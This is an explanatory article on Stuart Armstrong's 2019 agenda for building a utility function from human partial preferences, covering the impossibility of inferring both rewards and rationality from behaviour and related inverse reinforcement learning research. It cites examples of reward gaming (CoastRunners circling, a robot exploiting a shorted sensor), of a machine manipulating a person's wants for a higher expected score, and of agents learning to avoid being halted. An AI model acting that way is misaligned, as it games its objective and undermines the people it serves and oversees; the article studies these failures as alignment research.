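# Building a utility function from human preferences: Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda, model splintering and concept extrapolation

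## The project, its author and the terms it uses

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published version 0.9 of a research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a utility function that an artificial intelligence could act on. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the person would rather have. The preferences it would be built from include some that cover only a small part of life, some that conflict with each other, and some about which preferences to have. The agenda belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue.

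Designers often tell a learning system what to do by writing its scoring rule themselves, and even simple rules go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. An AI player trained to score points never finished the course, because it found a bug that let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles. The designers of a boat race could at least say what they had meant, but nobody can list everything that matters in planning a city, and its future residents want conflicting things. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2020) advertised a talk by Armstrong with the questions "What are human preferences anyway? And how can you code all this?"

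In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong described human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. A person may want both to save money and to eat out every night, may feel differently by next week, and may form an opinion only because somebody asked for one. Armstrong thought these first three problems were relatively easy to deal with, and that underdefined values were harder. In the interview's example, a dubious candidate wins an election and starts to govern in an authoritarian way. A voter who believes in resisting tyranny, but also in putting up with bad governments until the next election, now faces a case with features of both tyranny and bad government. In Armstrong's view, the voter has no preference here to discover, because they have never considered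 a situation quite like it.

### Armstrong and the Future of Humanity Institute

Armstrong came to the subject from geometry, with an Oxford doctorate on the holonomy of projective and conformal Cartan geometries, according to *Stuart Armstrong*, a university profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The profile lists past interests ranging from computational biochemistry to how to act when unsure of one's own preferences. Armstrong had also worked with the AI company DeepMind on "interruptibility", the problem of how to let people halt a learning machine without it learning to avoid being halted.

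The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to study large questions about humanity's future, including how that future might end. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough calls it one of the "quirkiest and most ambitious" academic institutes in the world. Its relations with the faculty soured. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. By then Armstrong had co-founded a company to continue part of the work.

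In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong also roughly outlined alignment research as it stood in 2019. Some researchers, notably at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, worked on technical problems that any approach would have to solve, such as keeping an AI's goals stable. Others hoped to get useful work out of a very capable AI without giving it human values, for instance by confining it to answering questions or limiting how much it could change the world. Armstrong had spent time on both ideas. In the agenda, he pursued the more demanding aim of building an AI that needs no such restraints because its own goal is the right one.

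Even that aim could be pursued indirectly, for example by putting Nick Bostrom, or a simulation of him, in a room for 500 years and adopting whatever he came up with. Armstrong chose instead to define each step openly, which he described as "doing everything the hard way in a sense".

### Rewards, policies and a commuter

The project uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If a commuter cycles to work or takes the bus each morning, in dry or wet weather, the weather is the state, and cycling or taking the bus is the action.

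A reward function gives a number to each combination of state and action. Armstrong and Mindermann let the numbers run from −1 to 1, so a commuter's reward function might give 0.8 to cycling on a dry day, −0.5 to cycling in the rain, and 0.3 to taking the bus in any weather. Her policy specifies what she does in every state. In this example, she cycles when it is dry and takes the bus when it is wet.

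Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for what connects the reward function to behaviour. The planner p maps a reward function R to a policy π, which they write as p(R) = π. A perfectly rational planner would always pick the action with the highest reward, and in a longer problem it would also consider the rewards that each action makes possible later. A human planner also contains all of the person's biases and lapses. If the commuter habitually oversleeps, takes the bus on fine mornings and regrets it, her reward function has not changed, but her planner is worse than the rational one.

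A utility function scores whole outcomes instead of single actions. For the commuter, it might rank entire years by how fit she stayed, how often she arrived soaked, and perhaps whether she kept a January promise to give up the car. One way to get such a score is to add up the rewards of every morning. Armstrong wanted more flexibility than that because people have preferences about history as well as the present. One of the agenda's examples is the preference for not speaking ill of the dead.

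Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, a problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed in 1998, an observer watches someone's choices, such as the commuter's, and tries to work out the reward function behind them. Armstrong and Mindermann say that simply copying the choices falls short when the machine has to do the task better than the human, when it has to work in a new environment, or when people need to understand its goal. A reward function is also usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy is.

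But the observer needs some view of how the commuter turns wants into actions. Most methods assume that people always choose the best action, or do so except for random mistakes. Human errors are often systematic, like the commuter's oversleeping, and an observer who assumes she plans well will conclude that she likes the bus.

Then it snows, and our observer has seen only dry mornings and wet ones. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike those a system was trained on. The commuter may have avoided cycling in the rain because she hates getting wet, in which case light, powdery snow may not bother her much. Or she may have been afraid of skidding, in which case snow is worse than rain. Both explanations fit every morning on record, so studying those mornings further won't show which is right. A system that learned from them will still produce an answer for snow, and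 it may be wrong.

### From an impossibility proof to a company

The work ran over eight years, with these main steps:

- 2017: Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how rational they are, even to an observer who favours simple explanations.
- 2019: Armstrong published the agenda, which looks for preferences inside people's mental models and so does not depend on behaviour alone.
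- 2020: Armstrong introduced the term "model splintering" for what happens when a concept that served well in familiar situations can be continued in several conflicting ways in a new one.
- 2022: Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman launched the company Aligned AI, in February of that year according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Aligned AI*, to work on extending concepts and values safely to new situations.
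- 2023: Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, reported that an agent using the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) could learn to pursue the intended goal in a video game after the goal had moved.
- September 2025: Armstrong and several co-authors published a paper on ACE itself, as a method for classifiers (systems that sort inputs into categories) whose labelled examples fit more than one rule.

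The 2019 agenda's first task is psychological, but Armstrong's emphasis later shifted. In the discussion under *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022), Armstrong described the newer work as carrying features and concepts over from one model of the world to another, and said this can be done without knowing human psychology, or even that humans exist. The newer work is therefore far easier to test, because experiments can use an image classifier or a video game, but it does not address the first task of 2019. Both projects still share a central problem, underdefined values, which can arise when a concept has several possible continuations.

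### The agenda's four parts

Armstrong placed the agenda in the broad family of inverse reinforcement learning, because the AI would do most of the work of inferring preferences. It could not do all of it. The 2017 proof meant that people would have to supply some assumptions about what counts as a preference, and the agenda is largely an attempt to choose those assumptions well. Its opening lists four parts:

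1. A way of working out the partial preferences of a human, whom Armstrong calls H.
2. A way of combining them into a utility function, U_H, that encodes them adequately.
3. Practical methods for estimating U_H, and ways of using its definition to improve other approaches to alignment.
4. The limits of the agenda, meaning the issues it does not cover, some of which may not fit the framework at all.

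A partial preference is a preference about a small part of the world, with everything else left as it is. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong gave the example of someone who is going to the cinema and would prefer to bring a person they like. The mental model behind this preference contains the film, the cinema-goer, and the friend's presence or absence. Almost everything else could be different without affecting the preference, so nobody could infer from it what the cinema-goer would want in general.

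Armstrong considered the first part the most important, since it determines what the pieces are, but he noticed that people tended to have strong opinions about the second. They could see how the pieces might fit together and had their own ideas about how to combine them.

U_H represents one person's preferences at one time or over a short period. Armstrong deliberately left out the question of how to merge different people's utility functions, along with several other problems that must be solved to make an AI fully safe.

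Within that scope, the agenda covers many topics briefly. Armstrong had written many short posts on its components, most of which hinted at a solution without working it out. He wanted a rough idea for every step so that he could find out early whether any step was impossible, rather than polish a few components and risk discovering the problem later. He also wanted U_H to be "adequate, rather than elegant", because he thought a search for elegance could sacrifice preferences that people really have.

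Armstrong agreed that the agenda was extremely ambitious, but argued that this was unavoidable. Any AI that determines most of humanity's future must come with answers to these problems, whether or not anyone has written them down. While an AI remains a tool, people can supply the answers themselves by judging what to ask it and what to do with the results. But as AI grows more powerful, it will lead people into unfamiliar situations where their judgement is less reliable, and this may happen too gradually for anyone to notice.

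If an AI reliably brings about good outcomes, something in or around the machine must distinguish good from bad. That is close to true by definition, but it does not follow that anyone has to build a utility function out of partial preferences. Armstrong nearly conceded this in the interview, saying that most of the listed problems would need solving "directly or indirectly" and that much depended on that phrase, but felt that quite a bit would have to be done directly.

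### Armstrong's own odds

When Armstrong published the agenda, he estimated at least a 10% chance that a safe or "friendly" AI could be developed this way, and a 95% chance that some of the ideas would be very useful to other alignment methods.

These are Armstrong's personal judgements, and he showed no calculation behind them. The lower figure is for the whole route working, from mental models to a usable U_H. The higher figure is for a handful of the ideas proving helpful elsewhere in the field, which could happen even if nobody ever computed a U_H. He gave no date for either estimate, so it is hard to say when either would have proved wrong.

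Armstrong was confident because he saw no large "conceptual holes" in the agenda, meaning places where a proposed solution is broken beyond repair. He did see many "implementation holes", where the idea seemed sound but the details were missing, but machine learning might fill those even without a formal solution. He acknowledged that such confidence is worth little. The researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name hoped to make major progress in about two months, and they could with some justification have said that their plan had no large conceptual holes either.

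## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants

Armstrong and Mindermann presented their 2017 proof at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, in 2018.

In their set-up, a person lives in a world with a fixed starting state, a limited list of actions, and set probabilities for what each action leads to. The observer knows all of this and the person's complete policy, so it can already predict what she will do in every state, including states she has never reached, and would learn nothing more by watching her for longer. Its only remaining task is to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is "compatible" with the policy if p(R) = π, and every compatible pair is a possible decomposition.

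### Any reward fits any behaviour

According to Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward function.

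Researchers already knew of two milder kinds of ambiguity. The first is that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This is harmless because the ranking of outcomes also stays the same. The second kind arises when an observer has seen a person in only one environment. If the person always acts optimally, the observer can resolve it by watching her in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that more environments need not help when her rationality is unknown.

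The same gap appears when an observer tries to work out how likely the behaviour is under a given reward function. The observer has to consider every planner the person might have and weight each by its plausibility, but can't get those weights from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

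### What a wrong guess can cost

A cautious machine might look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already identified a limit on this approach in a related problem, where a machine's reward readings may be false. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot could treat the shower reading as false and bake cakes instead, but if any kind of error is possible, the cake reading may be the false one.

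Everitt and colleagues measured failure by regret, the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the machine's policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann applied Everitt's regret bound to human preferences and showed that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function it cannot rule out gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. A policy loses under −R whatever it gains under R, so its regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R. At least one of the regrets is therefore at least half that gap. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

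Suppose a machine picks two meals for someone, each either salad or cake, and the reward for each meal runs from −1 to 1. Getting both right can earn 2 and getting both wrong can earn −2, so the worst possible regret, the gap between the two, is 4. A machine that fixes its choices in advance can have a regret of 4. If it tosses a coin for each meal instead, its average regret is at most 2, half the maximum, and no strategy can guarantee less.

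### Five explanations of one diet

Suppose the observer watches a woman who eats salad at work and cake at home. Most people would guess that she wants to eat salad but gives in to temptation at home. To write this as a pair (p_s, R_s), let R_s give 1 to salad and 0 to cake in both places. The planner p_s picks the option with the highest reward at work, but at home it picks cake whatever the rewards are.

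Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy equally well. They use these parts:

- The indifferent planner p_π ignores the reward function and always returns π.
- The greedy planner p_g picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its opposite, −p_g, picks the lowest.
- The reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else.

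Negating both the planner and the reward function in any pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged. The negative of a planner, −p, treats each reward function as its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) therefore produces the same behaviour as (p, R).

These are the rewards that each of the five pairs assigns:

| Pair | Salad at work | Cake at work | Salad at home | Cake at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
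| Indifferent (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sensible (p_s, R_s) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensible, negated (−p_s, −R_s) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The next table applies each planner to its rewards. The last column gives the menu a machine would choose if it maximised that reward function.

| Pair | Planner's rule | At work | At home | Machine's menu |
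|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follow π regardless | Salad | Cake | Anything |
| Greedy | Highest reward | Salad (1 beats 0) | Cake (1 beats 0) | Salad at work, cake at home |
| Anti-greedy | Lowest reward | Salad (−1 is below 0) | Cake (−1 is below 0) | Cake at work, salad at home |
| Sensible | Highest at work, cake at home | Salad (1 beats 0) | Cake (gives in) | Salad in both places |
| Sensible, negated | Lowest at work, cake at home | Salad (−1 is below 0) | Cake (gives in) | Cake in both places |

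All five pairs predict the same meals, yet every possible menu is best according to at least one of them. Asking the woman what she wants doesn't automatically settle which pair is right, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says "I'd rather have had the salad", the greedy pair can include a reward for saying exactly those words.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and under Occam's razor they should prefer the simplest. A rule of this kind usually makes learning possible despite "no free lunch" results like Theorem 1. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether it would help here, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

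A preference for simplicity fails here because applying the planner p to the reward function R in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A programmer who has the policy can build a degenerate pair with only a few more instructions. The reward function R_π returns 1 if an action is the one that π would pick and 0 otherwise, and the greedy planner is a short loop that compares the rewards of the available actions.

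How short these instructions are depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Complexities differ between any two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann deal with this by limiting which languages count. They consider four operations: three turn any compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, and the fourth flips the signs of planner and reward. They call a language "c-reasonable" if none of these operations ever adds more than c to the length of a pair's shortest program. In such a language, converting the simplest compatible pair into any of the three degenerate pairs adds at most c, so the complexity of each degenerate pair is within c of the minimum (Proposition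 7). The complexities of a pair and its negation also differ by at most c (Proposition 8).

If the simplest pair took a million bits and c were 500, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,000,500. Those 500 bits could still matter, since a standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. But the proof doesn't show that the sensible pair is the shorter one. Whether a pair or its negation is shorter may depend on conventions, since programmers minimise costs about as readily as they maximise rewards. Designing a language to favour sensible pairs would work, but the designer would need to know which pairs are sensible, and the observer doesn't know that.

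Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time seems to penalise the greedy pair, because its planner runs the whole policy again for every action it compares. But if planners can read the reward function's source code, a programmer can write one that recognises R_π and runs the policy only once. The indifferent pair avoids the penalty without this trick. Restricting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but would allow mixtures, such as one that applies the indifferent explanation to behaviour at work and the greedy one to behaviour at home.

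### The claim without a proof

Propositions 7 and 8, which are proved for c-reasonable languages, leave open whether the "reasonable" pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is. They state this as Conjecture 9 and argue for it, but do not prove it. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they note that formally defining this agreement would probably solve the original problem.

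They first argue that human irrationality is more complicated than it feels. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of this "anchoring" bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects each individual.

They also argue that any decomposition depends on who makes it. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition would therefore include information about the judge that is not in the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method and have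 not found one.

The first and last of these arguments are weak as they stand. Human behaviour is extremely complex, so a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate it. Physicists haven't found all the laws of nature either, but few people conclude that simplicity is a poor guide in physics.

A better argument that a sensible pair is longer than the indifferent and greedy pairs relies on the information it contains about errors. A sensible pair determines both what a person does and how far each choice falls short of what she wants. Under the other two pairs, this shortfall is always zero. If no short rule can derive the full pattern of a person's mistakes from her behaviour, the sensible pair must be longer. Nobody has found such a rule or shown that none exists.

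If Conjecture 9 is false, the sensible pair might be the simplest. The degenerate pairs and the negated pair would still be within c of it in complexity, so simplicity would favour the right answer only narrowly.

### Normative assumptions

Choosing between the pairs requires something beyond the behaviour. In the post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong uses that term for assumptions that can distinguish between two pairs that generate the same policy. One of the examples is "stated regret is accurate". If the woman says every evening that she wishes she hadn't eaten the cake, this assumption favours the sensible pair over the greedy one. It can't be applied in every case, because people sometimes lie or leave things out.

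People make these judgements about each other all the time. A friend who knew about the salad and the cake would probably suspect weak willpower. Hardly anyone would suggest that the woman hates salad and habitually chooses what she hates. But Theorem 1 applies to the friend as much as to a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, since people's judgements often agree, people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

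This shows that shared assumptions exist, but not that they are correct. The studies of culture and of the Allais paradox also suggest that people share only some of them. Language models learn from text full of such judgements and may pick up many of the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a small set of these assumptions, combined with enough data, would settle the rest.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

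The most common normative assumption in machine learning is that people are roughly good at getting what they want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how far this assumption holds. They describe a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine with the wrong theory of the student's biases might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

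Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around small grids with rewards on seven squares. Some were optimal, some short-sighted, some overconfident, and half also made random errors. A neural network had to learn both how the agents planned and what they wanted. It was first trained to imitate a perfectly rational planner, then adjusted its model of planning and its estimates of the rewards to fit 8,000 observed policies. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward a perfect planner could earn by optimising it.

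On average, this method scored 86.4% of the maximum, compared with 67.0% when assuming optimal agents and 79.7% when assuming agents that make random errors. When the network did not start from a rational planner, the score fell to 2.6%.

An appendix to the paper also reports how well each method predicted the agents' moves after the walls of the grid had changed. For the optimal agent, the results were:

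| Method | True reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational planner, no learning of biases | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, starting near-rational | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no rational start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Several moves are often equally good, so high prediction scores are hard to reach. Even so, the method that predicted behaviour best learned almost nothing useful about the rewards, while the one that predicted it worst recovered them almost perfectly. The theorem would lead us to expect this pattern, and it appeared in an ordinary neural network that nobody had designed to find degenerate answers.

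Assuming that people are nearly rational rules out the upside-down explanations but not the greedy pair, in which the woman is perfectly rational and has a real preference for cake at home. An observer who leans towards rationality will tend to favour the greedy pair over the sensible pair, so the assumption is least reliable where someone's failings are large and regular. The simulated agents were also much simpler than people, and Shah and colleagues describe their assumption that each agent has the same biases in many tasks as "very strong".

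### Learning from people whose goals are known

Shah and colleagues also gave the network 7,000 examples with known rewards so that it could first learn how the planner works. The average score rose to 89.5%. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) took this idea further. They accept the impossibility result and do not try to model how people plan. Their system learns directly from examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards.

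In one test, a simulated robot arm was supposed to pick up and place an object, but the demonstrations only showed an arm reaching towards the goal. An agent trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. The standard imitation methods made no progress. The system also came close to the maximum score on the 2019 grid tasks.

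The training covered 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. The method also needs new behaviour to resemble the behaviour it trained on. When the labels did not cover regions that the agent later explored, the method sometimes learned reward functions that the agent could exploit. Researchers know the true rewards in a simulator because they wrote them, but for a real person, somebody would first have to decide what she wanted in thousands of cases, and those decisions would contain the normative assumptions.

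### When the planner is known, or nearly known

Theorem 1 concerns observers who know nothing about the planner. Much recent work covers observers who know the planner exactly or are slightly wrong about it.

A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, includes an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more about the optimist's preferences than about the rational person's.

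Even when the planner is known, behaviour leaves some ambiguity about the reward. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour identifies the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". This potential changes the reward at each step without changing which plan is best, like a deposit that someone pays on entering a place and gets back on leaving.

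The ambiguity is harmless until the machine moves to a new environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the three standard models of behaviour, in which people act optimally, choose better actions more often than worse ones, or seek high reward while keeping their choices as random as they can. Under all three, an inferred reward function is good enough for the environment where the machine learned it, but isn't guaranteed to work in a different one. Observing people in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that the inferred reward will transfer if those environments differ enough in where actions lead, even when the observer can't fully identify the reward.

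Small mistakes about the planner are more worrying. Skalse and Abate found that slightly misjudging how much people discount the future, or what their actions lead to, can make the inferred reward function very wrong. They argue that no model of human behaviour will be free of such mistakes, and recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining them with other evidence.

A good fit doesn't show that the model is right, either. The third standard model, maximum entropy, can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025). It always yields a definite reward function, but this may not be the person's real one.

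*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that treating all reward functions as equally likely makes some policies likelier than others before anyone has observed anything. This apparently neutral choice therefore assumes knowledge that the observer doesn't have.

A person's beliefs are also unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from what an agent wants to how it thinks the world works. The woman in our example might eat cake at home because she believes that particular cake is healthy. Her meals so far don't reveal whether she believes this, but the belief affects what she would do if she read the label.

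### Do the degenerate pairs matter in practice?

A programmer could exclude the three degenerate pairs by hand, because they lead to absurd conclusions, such as that a person wants nothing or wants only to do whatever she does. But other pairs, including the mixtures, lie close to them, and excluding those requires more and more information about what a sensible answer looks like, until the programmer has described the sensible pair by hand. The later results suggest that a plausible but slightly wrong planner is the bigger practical danger, because it is much harder to notice than an absurd one.

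The choice of pair also affects whether a machine can recognise manipulation. Suppose an advertisement pushes someone into buying a product she has no use for. Under one pair she wanted the product, and under another the advertisement overrode her wants, but both predict the purchase. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could lead a machine to manipulate someone even when it is almost sure of the right answer. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to her original wants being the right ones to satisfy, and 1% to whatever she wants after manipulation. Leaving her alone scores 10 either way. Manipulating her into wanting something very easy to provide scores 200 by her new wants and 9 by her old ones. The expected score is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91, which is higher than 10, so the machine manipulates her.

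Their final example is a poker game in which Alice's behaviour doesn't reveal what she wants, but another kind of evidence does. Alice has a full house, which only an unlikely hand would beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may want to win Bob's affection by losing to him and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites.

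If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she wants to win or lose. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above 50%, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it was below 50%. Even then, we would have to assume that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. Nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain, and the first step of the 2019 agenda is to look for their equivalent in people's mental models.

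## Finding a person's partial preferences

The agenda's first task is to find the partial preferences in a person's mental models, such as "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" or not wanting to go down a certain alley for fear of being mugged. Each compares two situations that differ in one respect. To record such a preference, an observer has to prompt the person to call up the mental model. The observer must also work out what the model's parts refer to in the outside world, and note which situation the person prefers and how strongly.

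### Partial models

Armstrong's post *Partial preferences and models* describes a whole world by a list of N numbers. A partial model splits these into foreground variables y, which the person is thinking about, and background variables z, which she is ignoring. Together they specify a world, written y + z. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and the judgement that y⁺ + z is a better world than y⁻ + z for every background z in some set Z.

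For someone deciding whether to run or walk home, the foreground might include how tired she is and whether a friend is waiting. The background includes the GDP of Sweden and the position of the Voyager 2 spacecraft. These are irrelevant only within a normal range, since she would run if Voyager 2 were about to hit her. The set Z therefore contains her expectations about the world, which are mostly unspoken and often wrong. Armstrong later replaced this definition with a preorder, a more general ranking that can leave some pairs of situations uncompared, although he found it a less intuitive picture of how people think.

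The agenda also needs the strength of each preference, which Armstrong calls its weight. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he writes a judgement as a number J(A, B), with J(B, A) = −J(A, B). The sign shows which situation the person prefers, and the size is the weight. If J(rich, poor) were 3 and J(main road, alley) were 6, the second preference would be twice as strong. Only such ratios matter, because Armstrong uses the weights to compare a person's preferences with each other. But he calls the weight "difficult-to-define" and gives no way to read it directly from a brain. An observer might have to infer it from trade-offs, such as how much money the person would give up to avoid the alley.

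### Grounding the symbols

An observer who finds a pattern of brain activity still has to learn that it stands for "rich". Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong treats it as a question about prediction, though many others treat it as a question about what meaning is. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, an internal variable is a symbol for an outside variable, within a given set of environments, if someone who knows the first can predict the second well. One measure of this is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about the other.

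Suppose a greenhouse has an intruder on half of all nights, and a guard who looks inside judges correctly whether someone is there 90% of the time, whether or not there is an intruder. An observer who doesn't know the guard's belief has one bit of uncertainty about the intruder. Learning the belief reduces this to about 0.47 bits, so the belief provides about 0.53 bits of information. If intruders disguise themselves as tables and leave mannequins when they stay away, so that the guard is right only half the time, the belief provides no information. The same brain state is therefore a fairly good symbol for an intruder in the first set of environments but useless in the second.

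Armstrong applies the same test to a thermostat. In a laboratory, the current in its wire closely tracks the temperature. If the thermometer is in the sun or someone swaps the wire, it no longer does, so outside the laboratory it is more accurate to say that the thermostat measures current. A person who wants the right temperature would move the thermometer into the shade. Her estimate is therefore a good symbol of the temperature in many more environments, though a clever enough adversary could fool her too.

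In a narrow set of environments, one variable may stand for two concepts equally well. If every cat in a set of pictures is black and every dog is white, a neural network trained on them has an output that means "black" as much as it means "cat". Armstrong calls the features that normally accompany a concept its web of connotations. "Black" is in the web for "cat" in those pictures but not in the ordinary world, where the web includes "has paws" and "gives birth to live young". "Gives birth to live young" could gradually drop out if people started breeding cats in artificial wombs. Armstrong argued that an observer rarely has to choose between closely connected interpretations of a variable, because most mental models are about ordinary life, where those interpretations agree.

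### Which variables to compare

An observer who can define variables however they like could ground anything in anything. In *Finding the variables*, Armstrong illustrates this by adapting an argument about a waterfall by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The observer lists every state a nearby waterfall is in whenever the guard believes there is an intruder, then defines a variable as "the waterfall is in one of those states". This variable matches the guard's belief perfectly, but only because the observer used that belief to choose the states in its long definition. Armstrong therefore requires outside variables to have short definitions that make sense without any knowledge of the guard's mind.

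A variable can be a function of a person's internal state without being one of her concepts. For example, a superintelligent machine with access to all of her sensory data could calculate the temperature much better than she can feel it, but the result wouldn't be her idea of heat. Armstrong suggests starting from how people use a concept, for example by finding which parts of the brain respond to the question "are you feeling hot?" and which produce the answer "yes". The prediction test can then check whether this variable tracks temperature, but the test fails if someone chose the variable because it correlates with temperature.

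The test can only check a match that somebody has already proposed. In a reply to the agenda, *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Charlie Steiner asked how much of the difficulty lies in proposing one. Steiner suspected that extracting a preference together with its mental model requires a general ability to interpret people as having beliefs and wants. Human values appear only at a level of description more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. A machine trained only to predict people will tend towards lower levels and may never use the concepts that people use.

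Steiner also doubted that researchers should design so many of the parts by hand. In image recognition, large models with a lot of computing power outperformed hand-designed features. A commenter on a short summary of the agenda made a similar point about recognising pictures of cats. Armstrong was willing to believe that, given the right data, the same methods could learn how people understand each other's minds, but he pointed out that this would not solve the problem of underdefined preferences.

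### One-step hypotheticals

People have very few of their preferences in mind at once. Someone busy explaining an idea isn't thinking about politics or music, though she could immediately answer a question about either. But a question can also create a new preference, and further conversation with the questioner can create more extreme ones.

Armstrong proposes finding partial preferences through one-step hypotheticals, short prompts that lead a person to form a mental model and make a judgement within it. A prompt could be a friend's question, an email or something on television, and she doesn't have to reply. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" is acceptable because it needs no long description that might sway her. Each prompt is supposed to be the first in some short period, perhaps a week. Her basic preferences are then all the reactions she would have had to a vast number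 of prompts, if each had come first. Nobody can test every prompt this way, so the AI would have to estimate her reactions.

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines an observer asking someone to price a small violin. The hypothetical answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question mentions, accurately, that the violin is handmade. The observer could take the average, give extra weight to the evening answers because there are fewer of them, or try to decide whether her morning or evening self represents her better. In reality, the observer would get one or two answers before the questions changed her attitude to the violin, and would have to infer the rest from how she prices other things.

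A question meant to elicit one partial preference can make someone think through several considerations instead. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of ten firefighters who could save a relic from the fire at Notre-Dame, with a 10% chance that all of them die. If someone immediately thinks that no object is worth a human life, that is a simple partial preference. Someone else might consider the relic's history, the feelings of believers, the risks that firefighters accept and the years of life they could lose. Armstrong counts each of these considerations as a preference, but not the final verdict, because the verdict doesn't come from any single mental model.

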